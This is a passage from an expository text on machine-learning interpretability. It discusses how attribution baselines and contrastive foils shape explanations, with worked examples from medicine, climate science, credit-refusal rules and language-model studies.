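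In *Causation and Contrast Classes* (2008), Robert Northcott considered causal claims that contrast an event with a whole class of alternatives. He concluded that causation is well defined in these cases only if every alternative in the class would have led to a different outcome or none would have. Suppose that the alternatives to the rain on the night (1, 1, 0) are a dry night and a cloudburst. N would still have forecast a flood in the cloudburst, but not on the dry night. The rain therefore caused the forecast when contrasted with dry weather, but not when contrasted with a cloudburst. On Northcott's account, the question of whether rain "rather than some other weather" caused the forecast has no answer, because the class includes both alternatives.

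Choosing a baseline means choosing an alternative value for every feature and an output to compare with the actual one. A different baseline can therefore change the attribution scores, their signs and their total.

### One forecast, three baselines

N outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0), the night with heavy rain, a blocked drain and a silent alarm. The table compares that night with three others.

| Baseline | N on the baseline | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
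|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0): dry, drain clear, alarm silent | 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0): rain, drain clear, alarm silent | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1): dry, drain clear, alarm sounding | 1 | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) |

If the baseline is the dry night (0, 0, 0), the rain and the blockage share the credit equally, as before. If the baseline is (1, 0, 0), a night when it rained just as hard, the blockage gets all the credit because only the drain differs from the actual night.

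The baseline (0, 0, 1) could be the night of the burst pipe. N forecast a flood then too, so the scores must add up to 0, though none of them is 0. Silencing the alarm lowers the forecast by 1 unless the rain and the blockage are both already in place, which happens in two of the six orders. The alarm's Shapley value is therefore −4/6, or −2/3. The rain and the blockage each add 1 only in the two orders where they come last, so each has a value of 1/3.

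Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two nights. The forecast falls from 1 to 1/2 at the midpoint, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and then rises back to 1. The forecast's slope with respect to the alarm is 1 along the whole line, and the alarm's value falls by 1, so the alarm scores −1. The slopes for the rain and the blockage are 1 only on the second half of the line, so they score 1/2 each. The two methods give different sizes for these effects but the same signs: the alarm's silence lowered the forecast, and the rain and the blockage raised it.

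Shapley values have now given the rain scores of 1/2, 0 and 1/3 for the same forecast by the same network. Each score measures the rain's contribution relative to a different baseline, so the three don't contradict one another. A householder may ask why there is a warning tonight when there was none on a quiet dry night, or when last week's equally heavy rain produced none. The blocked drain fully explains the difference from last week. Someone who asks why the warning has not gone away since the pipe burst needs to know that the alarm has stopped but two other causes have replaced it.

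It is a mistake to use a score from one baseline to answer a question about another. The rain scores 0 from (1, 0, 0), yet without the rain N would have output 0. The score means that rain does not distinguish the two nights, and an engineer who concluded from it that N ignores rain would be wrong. Sarpong and Commey similarly regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. They count it as a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used or present a baseline-dependent attribution as canonical.

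### How people choose a comparison

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in *Norm Theory* (1986) that each event brings its own alternatives to mind, which people construct afterward instead of relying only on what they expected beforehand. People find it easier to imagine an exceptional circumstance replaced by a normal one than the reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a driver who almost never gives lifts and a driver who often does each pick up a hitchhiker and get robbed. Most people expect the first driver to feel more regret, although both suffered the same loss.

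Norm theory suggests that people would blame the flood forecast on the blocked drain in a town where it rains most nights, and on the rain in a dry town where sand always fills the drains.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the baseline of integrated gradients similarly, observing that people who assign blame implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They represented the cause's absence with a single input. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2020) is closer to norm theory, which it explicitly draws on. Merrick and Taly treat a Shapley attribution as a contrastive explanation of an input relative to a distribution of reference inputs, and they ask users to first state the comparison they have in mind.

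Norm theory describes how people pick alternatives, but their habits are not always a good guide. An auditor often wants to examine what everyone else treats as normal. For example, if a lender has always penalised applicants from one district, its staff may not consider that there could have been no penalty.

### Baselines without information

A natural baseline is an input that contains no information. For images, this is usually a black image, in which every pixel is 0. Integrated gradients assigns an attribution of 0 to any feature whose value is the same in the baseline and the input, so black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black.

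*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, compared baselines for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The baselines included constant colours, blurred copies of the image, random noise and images from the training data. With a black baseline, the dark body of a black beetle gets no credit for the label "beetle". A white baseline causes the same problem for white objects. According to Martino and Tschiatschek, the article showed that each baseline corresponds to a different notion of a missing feature.

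The blind spot matters more in medicine, where low values can be the symptom. In manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus, a disorder may show up as the absence of normal pressure waves. A baseline of zeros then resembles the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, tested nine baselines for integrated gradients on manometry recordings, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and MRI scans of the brain. Each test image had the diseased region outlined, and one measure was the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline. The table gives that share for seven of the baselines, in per cent.

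| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| All ones | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| Average over 50 training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Generated healthy image (diffusion model) | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| Generated healthy image (autoencoder) | 72 | 88 | 61 |

A blurred baseline did better than a zero baseline on the chest X-rays, by 5 percentage points, but worse on the manometry recordings and much worse on the brain scans. These results don't support Sarpong and Commey's general advice that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate. A black image may be a reasonable contrast when disease appears as a bright patch but a poor one when it appears as missing pressure, because whether an image is empty of information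 depends on what its values mean.

Martino and Tschiatschek therefore look for the absence of information in the network's output. Their method, FRInGe, uses a target at which the network assigns every class the same probability. They compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. One test restored the pixels of a blurred image in order of their attribution scores and checked whether the network's confidence rose in line with the size of those scores. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 on this test, ordinary integrated gradients 0.443, and BlurIG, a variant that blurs the image progressively, 0.577. FRInGe had the highest average among the established methods on five of the six classifiers. When only the order of the pixels mattered, BlurIG scored higher than FRInGe on ResNet-18, 0.563 to 0.492.

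Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that BlurIG benefits from a test that also uses blurring. Any test that removes or restores pixels has the same problem, because the tester has to replace the missing pixels with something. The replacement pixels are the test's own baseline, and the test is likely to favour attributions that use a similar one.

A more basic problem is that many inputs can produce an uninformative output. If we read N's output as the probability of a flood, the uninformative value is 1/2. N outputs 1/2 on (1/2, 1, 0), (1, 1/2, 0) and (3/4, 3/4, 0). From these baselines, integrated gradients gives (1/2, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 0) respectively. The rain gets all, none or half of the credit, depending on which baseline we choose.

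FRInGe's search procedure determines which of the many candidates to use. It limits the size of each step and penalises rough textures, and Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that these settings make its path depend on how the input is represented. They add that equal probabilities are only one possible target. A user could instead aim for a tie between two classes, or for an output that favours a chosen alternative. Equal probabilities are still a specific point of comparison, and they suit a user who wants to know what moved the network's output away from uniform.

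### Averages over data

Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, averages attributions over many baselines instead of relying on a single one that may not be neutral. It draws the baselines from a background distribution, usually the training data. Martino and Tschiatschek report that averaging makes the result more stable and less dependent on any one baseline. In the medical tests, however, averaging over 50 training images did better than a baseline of zeros only on manometry. It tied on the chest X-rays and did 10 points worse on the brain scans.

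The average still depends on which data go into it, even when the network and the input stay the same. Suppose that in a wet town it rains every night, the alarms are silent and one drain in ten is blocked. For the night (1, 1, 0), nine out of ten baselines are then (1, 0, 0) and the tenth is (1, 1, 0), so the Shapley values are (0, 0.9, 0) and the drain gets all the credit. If it rains on one night in ten in the dry town with sand in every drain, the same calculation gives (0.9, 0, 0), which credits the rain instead.

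If every baseline in the background distribution has the same value for a feature as the actual input, that feature scores 0, even if changing it would reverse every output. Norm theory would lead us to expect this, and it makes sense if the question is what distinguishes this input from its neighbours. But it makes the score a poor way to find out what the network relies on.

Averaging can also combine cases that Northcott would keep apart. Suppose half the baselines for (1, 1, 0) are (0, 1, 0), the dry night, and the other half are (2, 1, 0), the cloudburst. The rain scores 1 against the dry night and 0 against the cloudburst, so its average is 1/2, which matches neither comparison. In a more complicated network, positive and negative scores could cancel out and make an influential feature look irrelevant. Merrick and Taly address this by examining the attributions for separate reference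 inputs and grouping similar ones, so the user can see whether the average combines two different explanations.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues also tried averaging over healthy people only, which seems sensible when the patient is sick. With 50 healthy images as baselines, the share of attribution outside the outlined region was 82 per cent for manometry, 92 for chest X-rays and 74 for brain scans, almost the same as with a mixed sample of training images. Chests and heads vary in shape from person to person, so most of the differences between the healthy images and the patient's have nothing to do with the disease.

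### The nearest input with a different output

A closer comparison would be with the same patient in good health. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues set three conditions for a medical baseline, which they call semantic missingness. The network's output for the baseline should show almost no evidence of the disease, the baseline should be a plausible medical image, and it should differ as little as possible from the actual image. No such image of the patient normally exists, so they generated one in two ways. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, which the method adjusts with feedback from the classifier until the decoded image looks healthy. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it, steering the result towards a healthy image without using the classifier.

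The generated baselines did best overall, as the table shows. Compared with a baseline of zeros, the better of the two generated baselines cut the share of attribution outside the outlined diseased region from 85 to 72 per cent on manometry, from 92 to 85 on the chest X-rays and from 65 to 60 on the brain scans. Only the baseline changed, so this is strong evidence that the choice matters in practice. Most of the attribution still fell outside the diseased region on all three kinds of image.

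It is less clear that the new attributions describe the classifier better. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues prove that with a "perfect" counterfactual baseline, one that differs from the input only in the features responsible for the prediction, integrated gradients gives 0 to all the others. But integrated gradients gives 0 to any feature that the baseline leaves unchanged, regardless of why it is unchanged. To build a perfect baseline, someone must already know which features are responsible, so integrated gradients only divides the credit among them.

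A generated baseline can be misleading when the network relies on something unexpected. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A generator might repair the lung but leave the tube in place. The tube would then score 0, although the classifier depends on it. Because the tube lies outside the outlined region, the attribution would also overlap better with the outline, so the method would score higher while hiding the fault that an engineer most needs to find.

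Geiger, Wagner and colleagues found a hint that their classifiers use information outside the outlines. They took the attribution from the zero baseline and deleted everything outside the diseased region, which left a map with no false attributions by their standard. They then replaced pixels in the order of this map's scores. The classifier's confidence should have dropped quickly, but the map did worse than they expected on all three datasets. Either the classifiers used other parts of the images or the replacement pixels disrupted their predictions, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues decided not to rely on such tests because they wanted to measure medical meaning. But if the classifiers do use information outside the outlines, a faithful attribution should reflect that. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that overlap measures in general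 conflate agreement with human annotators and agreement with the model.

The quality of an attribution depends on the attribution method as well as the baseline. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues tested this by using the plain difference between the actual and generated images as an attribution. With the autoencoder, 89 per cent of this difference map fell outside the outline on brain scans, compared with 61 per cent when they used the same generated image as a baseline for integrated gradients. Generated images contain many accidental changes, and integrated gradients gives little weight to changes that don't affect the classifier's output. On manometry, however, the difference map was slightly better than integrated gradients at ranking pixels inside the outline above the others (0.33 against 0.32, where the maximum is 1), so most of the success in locating the disease there came from generating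 a good healthy image.

They also tested a case with a known answer by adding a tumour-shaped object to half of a set of healthy brain scans and training a classifier to detect it. Each original scan was therefore an exact counterfactual for its altered copy. As they moved the baseline from the original scan through the generated ones to a black image, the attribution's overlap with the object gradually fell. This fits their second theorem, that the error in an attribution is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline and the perfect one. The theorem limits only the worst case, so a more distant baseline can still do better on a given image. It also assumes that the network's slopes change gradually, but N's slopes jump at its kinks. Most importantly, it defines error as the difference from the attribution that the perfect baseline would give, which assumes that this is the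 right comparison.

Another difficulty is that the nearest input depends on how the user measures distance and breaks ties. On the night (1, 1, 0), two inputs of zeros and ones tie as the nearest on which N outputs 0. They are (0, 1, 0), which removes the rain, and (1, 0, 0), which removes the blockage. Whichever the user picks, the feature it removes gets all the credit. If intermediate values are possible and lowering the forecast to 1/2 is enough, the nearest input by straight-line distance is (3/4, 3/4, 0), which changes both features. But a user who measures distance by the number of features changed would again have to choose between the rain and the blockage.

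### Baselines chosen for the question

The most defensible approach is to choose the baseline to fit the question. Antonios Mamalakis, Elizabeth Barnes and Imme Ebert-Uphoff argued for this in *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023), a study of networks in climate science. Their network received a map of one year's temperatures from one of a large set of simulations of past and future climate, and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. This averaging separates long-term warming from natural ups and downs. They explained the network's estimates with several attribution methods and baselines, and the attributions differed substantially between baselines because each baseline corresponded to a different scientific question.

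For an estimate about the year 2050, a baseline made from nineteenth-century maps would show which regions' warming since then accounts for the higher figure. A baseline from the 2020s would limit the comparison to later warming. If the temperatures are in degrees Celsius, a map of zeros represents a planet at freezing point everywhere. Antarctica would be colder than this baseline and the Sahara hotter, even if neither had warmed. Few climate scientists would choose that comparison deliberately, but they may get it from software that uses zeros by default.

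In particle physics, the baseline can be an average over background events, the ordinary collisions from which physicists try to distinguish a signal. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work by Bardhan and colleagues (2024) in which this baseline gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros. The average works well here because physicists want to know what makes an event different from the background.

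In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) computes "rational Shapley values" by selecting reference inputs according to what the individual user believes and wants. In one example, Bert and Ernie have identical entries in a diabetes dataset. Both want to lower their risk, but Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. Their relevant alternatives therefore differ, and the same model gives them different attributions for the same input.

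A baseline chosen in this way can also hide a feature's effect. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 50 points from every woman's application. If the lender explains a woman's refusal by comparing her with other women, her sex scores 0. If the background distribution is half men and half women, it scores −25, and if it consists of men only, −50. All three calculations are correct, but the first is useless to anyone looking for discrimination. Choosing alternatives by what a user wants also risks confirmation bias, which Watson discusses. Fixing the question before computing any scores helps, as does letting people affected by the output, as well as the model's owner, propose comparisons.

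The other three proposed baselines can each be useful for a particular kind of question, but none is the right default for every attribution. A baseline with an undecided output helps show what moved the network to a decision. An average over a population helps show what is unusual, and a nearby input with a different output helps show what separated this case from the alternative.

### Reporting the baseline

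If attribution scores depend on the baseline, readers need to know which one was used. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy traces local attributions to five choices. One is the reference, their term for a baseline or background distribution. The others are how to define the network's output when a feature is absent, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and which quantity to pass back through the network. Not every method involves all five.

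They turn the taxonomy into a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display
3. the baseline or background distribution
4. how the method represents an absent feature
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation error and any randomness
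8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failure modes that may apply

For a single baseline, the third item means stating what it was, such as a zero input, an average or a blurred image. For a background distribution, it means naming the source and the number of samples. Sarpong and Commey also suggest comparing these details before concluding that two attributions conflict. They count the methods as substantively disagreeing only if the outputs, features, baselines and definitions of absence match and approximation error cannot explain the gap.

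The checklist is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. It would prevent many misunderstandings, but a study can satisfy the third item without justifying its baseline. One of Sarpong and Commey's own illustrations is a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained using 1,000 reference records from the training data. They say where the records come from but not why an applicant should be compared with them. The choice of records can change the reason an applicant receives for a credit decision.

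### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must give specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. For refusals based on a credit score, the official commentary on section 9(b)(2) from the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, has long accepted two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use another method that gives results substantially similar to either.

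Suppose a lender adds up points for income, credit history and existing debt. The pass mark is 78, so the lender refuses an applicant with 65 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passing | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| History | 30 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 15 |
| Debt | 15 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 80 | 15 | 89 | 24 |

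Income is the applicant's largest shortfall compared with people who barely passed, but the smallest compared with all applicants, where credit history is the largest. Because the total is a simple sum, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients would all give these shortfalls, with a minus sign, if the lender used the averages as baselines. The difference between the two rankings therefore comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

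The barely passing group seems the better baseline for an applicant who wants to know what separated her from approval, since its members were approved by a small margin. Even this comparison does not show which change would have been enough for her to pass. Raising her income score to that group's average would bring her to 75 points, still below the pass mark. Raising her history score to the average of all applicants would bring her to 80, which is enough to pass.

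The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, and the changes take effect on July 21, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the core changes, which concern policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes. They don't include the choice of reasons for a refusal. But a summary of core changes could omit changes to the comments on section 9(b)(2), so a lender should check the current wording before relying on either comparison.

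Applicants may have no way of knowing which comparison the lender used. Appendix C of Regulation B (CustomsMobile copy, last checked for updates in August 2026) allows a notice to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. Similarly, one lender could give this applicant "income" as a reason and another could give "credit history", and neither would have to say whom it had compared her with.

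## How does the answer change when the question is why this output rather than that one?

A baseline specifies an alternative to the input, but people who ask about an output often have an alternative output in mind too, called the foil. Someone who sees a classifier label a photograph "crow" may already accept that it shows a bird and want to know why the label wasn't "magpie".

### Lipton's difference condition

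In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition for such answers. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the actual events that led to Q not happening. The crow's black belly is a cause of the label "crow", and its counterpart, a magpie's white belly, is missing from the photograph.

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) points out that Lipton's condition differs from an earlier proposal by David Lewis, who looked for an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q if Q had happened. Lewis explained why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 by saying that Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. Suppose Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. But it would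 no longer explain his choice, and it would fail Lipton's condition because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question requires much more, a full account of why P happened and another of why Q did not. Miller illustrates the reply with a program that classifies arthropods. If we know only that the animal in an image has four wings, we can't give the full cause of the label "bee", but we can explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly", because flies have two wings.

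### Miller's definition and its repair

Miller translated Lipton's condition into structural causal models, building on Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A contrastive cause of P rather than Q is a pair of settings for the same variables, one actual and one alternative, that meets five conditions:

- The actual values are at least part of an actual cause of P.
- Q did not happen.
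- In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the alternative values would be at least part of a cause of Q.
- Every variable in the pair differs between the two settings.
- No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

In the arthropod program, a bee has six legs, five compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same number of legs and eyes, no stinger and two wings. Any combination that matches no known animal gets the label "unknown". Having six legs is a cause of the label "bee", because with seven the output would have been "unknown", but the leg count fails the fourth condition because a fly also has six legs. Only the stinger and the number of wings explain "bee" rather than "fly".

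Miller proves that switching all the contrastive causes to their alternative values produces the foil, but switching only some of them may not. For example, an animal with two wings and a stinger matches nothing in the program, so its label would be "unknown". The number of wings is a correct answer to the contrastive question, even though changing it alone would not have produced the label "fly".

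Miller gives a separate definition for questions about two actual cases, such as why the program labelled one image "bee" and another "fly". He calls the second outcome a surrogate because it occurred, whereas a foil is hypothetical. If the foil is impossible, neither definition applies. For example, someone who asks why the program didn't answer "wasp" should learn that it has no such label.

Another of Miller's theorems shows that the contrastive causes of P rather than Q are the ordinary causes of P under the assumption that only P or Q could have happened. With inputs of 0 and 1, the flood forecaster N has only two outputs, so this assumption is always true and "why a warning rather than no warning?" has the same answer as "why a warning?".

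Miller also defined contrastive explanations, which must cite a contrastive cause and give the questioner new information. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, showed that this definition can produce absurd answers. In one of their examples, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has spilled. N has the same structure, since it forecasts a flood if the alarm sounds, or if it rains and the drain is blocked. Suppose a householder knows that the alarm has sounded and that, if it is raining, the drain is blocked, but doesn't know whether it is raining. She asks why N forecast a flood rather than no flood. By Miller's definition, one correct explanation is that it was dry rather than raining.

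The fault comes from an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, on which Miller relied. Under that definition, "the alarm sounded and it was dry" already counted as an explanation, and the contrastive version kept only the irrelevant part, the dry weather. McAreavey and Liu rebuilt Miller's definition on two later accounts of explanation, by Halpern and by Borner. Under both new versions, the alarm counts as an explanation and the dry weather does not. All three versions take part of an explanation of P and part of an explanation of Q and keep the variables whose values differ, so a contrastive explanation is only as good as the account of explanation it is built on.

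### Subtracting one attribution from another

Attribution methods have a simpler recipe. Suppose that three features of the photograph contribute to the classifier's scores as follows.

| Feature | Crow | Magpie | Crow minus magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black belly | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The beak contributes most to the score for crow, but only the belly explains crow rather than magpie. The last column is the attribution for a new output, the lead of crow over magpie. For any method that satisfies the linearity axiom, we can get it by subtraction:

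φᵢ(f_P − f_Q) = φᵢ(f_P) − φᵢ(f_Q)

For the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients, subtracting one output's attributions from the other's gives the attributions for the difference in their scores, provided that both use the same baseline where the method needs one. This does not work for methods that discard signs. If a feature's slope is 2 for the crow score and −1 for the magpie score, its slope for crow's lead over magpie is 3, but the sizes of the two slopes differ by only 1. With such methods, we have to subtract the scores first and then attribute the difference.

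Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their scores. Here, crow's lead of 3 makes it e³, or about 20, times as probable as magpie, whatever the scores of the other labels.

Subtracting one output's score from the other's hides where the difference came from. A feature scores 3 if it adds 3 to crow and nothing to magpie, but also if it lowers crow by 1 and magpie by 4. In the second case, the feature helped crow beat magpie but lowered crow's own score, so it isn't a cause of crow's high score. Showing separate columns for crow, magpie and the difference avoids this confusion.

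### Experiments on text

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the idea inside text classifiers. In their last layer, these networks compute each label's score as a weighted sum of the same internal numbers, h. The fact's lead over the foil is therefore also a weighted sum of h, with weights u = w_P − w_Q. Projecting h onto u discards everything in h that does not affect the lead. To test a feature, they removed it and measured the change in p_P / (p_P + p_Q), the fact's share of the two labels' combined probability.

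One classifier predicted whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such classifiers tend to answer "follows" when all the main words of one sentence also appear in the other. Removing the information about this overlap changed the share by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" but by 0.006 when it was "contradicts". The classifier used overlap almost entirely to rule out "neutral", which an attribution for "follows" alone would not have shown.

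Another classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies. Information about gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". The next largest effect for a pair of professions was 0.225. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. The removal step erases only information that a linear test can find in the last layer, so a small effect doesn't prove that the network didn't use a concept in earlier layers.

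Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, studied models that choose the next word from tens of thousands. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give most credit to the last word of the prompt, which mainly explains why the next word ends in "-ing". When the question was why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out.

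In one study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, giving 4,000 answers in all. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with an ordinary gradient-based attribution and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. With occlusion, they were right 63.1 per cent of the time using the ordinary version and 64.6 per cent using the contrastive one. These gains are small, even though the task suits contrastive explanations because the students had to choose between two words. When GPT-2 had chosen wrongly, which is when an engineer most needs help, none of the explanations raised accuracy above 52.3 per cent, barely better than guessing.

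In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) questioned whether people explain contrastively by default. Annotators read 100 biographies and marked the words that showed why someone was, say, a surgeon, or why they were a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked 8 words on average without a foil and 4 with one, but largely agreed on which words mattered. Contrastive and ordinary attributions from the classifiers matched the annotators' choices about equally well. On two sentiment tasks with two labels each, the two kinds of attribution were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.99 out of 1, as we would expect from Miller's theorem.

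This is good evidence that contrast is not a universal feature of human explanation, but weaker evidence that foils are unnecessary for networks. The biographies had only five possible labels, and a word such as "surgery" separates a surgeon from all the others, so changing the foil changes the explanation little. A language model has far more alternatives, and different words in the prompt can rule out different ones.

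Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the approach on mistakes that newer language models made on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer and explained its lead over a better token, the foil. Substituting the foil had to put the answer back on a correct course, and the wrong token had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil. Only 17.0 per cent of failures on a benchmark of long multi-step tasks yielded a usable pair, compared with 40.7 per cent on mathematics problems and roughly 196 of 926 failures across all four benchmarks. The attributions were informative for only some of these. Many mistakes may have no single token at which a "rather than" question makes sense.

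### Comparing an image with a group

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an image with actual examples instead of with another label's score. In Miller's terms, the examples are surrogates. The paper motivates this with a model that predicts whether students pass a language test from their reading and writing scores, and is more sensitive to writing. One failing student writes as well as the average passing student but reads badly. A gradient-based explanation attributes his failure to his writing, while a comparison with the students who passed attributes it to his reading.

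For images, DiffCAM takes the average activation of each channel in the network's last feature layer, which gives a vector z. It does the same for a reference group with mean μ, and computes a weight for each channel:

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

The matrix S records how the group's members vary. Suppose the image differs from the group's mean by 2 on each of two unrelated channels, and the group's variation is 1 on the first and 4 on the second. The weights are then 2 and 1/2, because a difference counts for more where the group varies less. The heat map is the sum of the channels' activation maps, weighted by these values.

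The user chooses the comparison group. Comparing the crow photograph with magpie photographs would help explain why the network chose one label over the other, while comparing it with other crows would show what is unusual about this one. Li and colleagues compared misread handwritten zeros with other zeros, and the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray marks.

DiffCAM was also tested on photographs of 200 bird species, with annotated body parts as the correct answer. When the foil was a random species, its precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.15, while three rival methods reached at most 0.81 and 0.09. When the foil was a similar species, its precision fell to 0.61, just above the best rival's 0.60, and its recall of 0.17 equaled the best rival's. On chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, DiffCAM located the marked areas better than the established method Grad-CAM, scoring 0.492 to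 Grad-CAM's 0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

DiffCAM does not use the classifier's scores. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage because the method also works on networks without labels. But DiffCAM can therefore highlight a difference that had no effect on the output. If the language-test model ignored reading, reading would still set the student apart from those who passed, but improving it would not change his result. In a test on 1,000 ordinary photographs, replacing the pixels DiffCAM highlighted lowered the network's confidence about as much as replacing those highlighted by rival methods. The differences DiffCAM finds therefore often affect the classifier's output, but a user has to change them to check.

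### Who should choose the foil?

As Miller points out, the foil shows what the person asking expected and so what they don't understand, which is a good reason to let them choose it. For an engineer investigating a mistake, the correct label is the natural foil, and Jacovi and colleagues used it for this purpose. If nobody has specified a foil, software can use the label with the second-highest score. Eberle and colleagues do this in one example, explaining why the model predicted "nurse" rather than "psychologist".

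The runner-up is a reasonable default for the comparison because it came closest to winning, but it can change for trivial reasons. Suppose the classifier also has a label for jackdaw, to which the beak contributes 3, the wings −0.6 and the belly 1.5, for a total of 3.9. Magpie is the runner-up with 4, so the belly explains the result. If a slight change in the lighting lowers magpie's score to 3.8, jackdaw becomes the runner-up. The differences between crow and jackdaw are 0 for the beak, 2.6 for the wings and 0.5 for the belly, so the wings now get most of the credit, although nothing about the score for crow has changed.

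A badly chosen foil can also hide a fault. When Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns in biographies that the classifier had labelled "paralegal", the label's share fell by 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the foil, but by only 0.02 points with "composer". A company that wanted its classifier to look fair could choose "composer" as the foil. An auditor should try every label as the foil and report the largest effects, as Jacovi and colleagues did.

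Explaining a language model's choice of word against each alternative, or foil, separately would produce thousands of explanations. Yin and Neubig grouped foils with similar explanations so that a user could read one explanation for each group. When the model's word was "he", for example, one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and other female forms.

### Causes that the fact and the foil share

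Contrastive answers are short because they omit whatever supported both outputs equally. The questioner often wants this, but the omission can hide a serious error. Suppose that most of the bird photographs used in training came from one website and carry its watermark, and that the watermark adds 4 to the scores for both crow and magpie. The watermark's attribution for crow rather than magpie is 0, yet without it the classifier might not have recognised a bird at all. An engineer would find the error by looking at the attribution for crow alone, or by choosing a more distant foil, such as "lorry".

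Jacovi and colleagues measured how much a contrast leaves out. They kept only the part of the last layer's input that separated the fact from the foil and recorded how much the probabilities of all the labels changed. For biographies that the classifier had labelled "attorney", the change was 2.2 on their scale when the foil was "paralegal" and 0.5 when it was "DJ". The contrast with the similar profession left out far more of what the output depended on, and people are most likely to ask about similar alternatives.

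## Must a cause make a difference in every context?

The claim that rain drives N's flood forecasts is about many nights. A baseline and a foil specify the comparison for one input, but a general claim also covers inputs on which the feature behaves differently. In N, rain changes the forecast from 0 to 1 when the drain is blocked and the alarm is silent, and it changes nothing in any other context. Throughout the 1980s, philosophers argued over whether a factor that makes a difference in only some contexts counts as a cause.

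### Contextual unanimity

*Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) starts from a letter Cartwright received from her insurer. The insurer told her that its customers lived longer than those of commercial companies, though buying a policy would not lengthen her life. She argued that only causal laws can separate effective strategies, such as giving up smoking, from useless ones, such as buying that policy.

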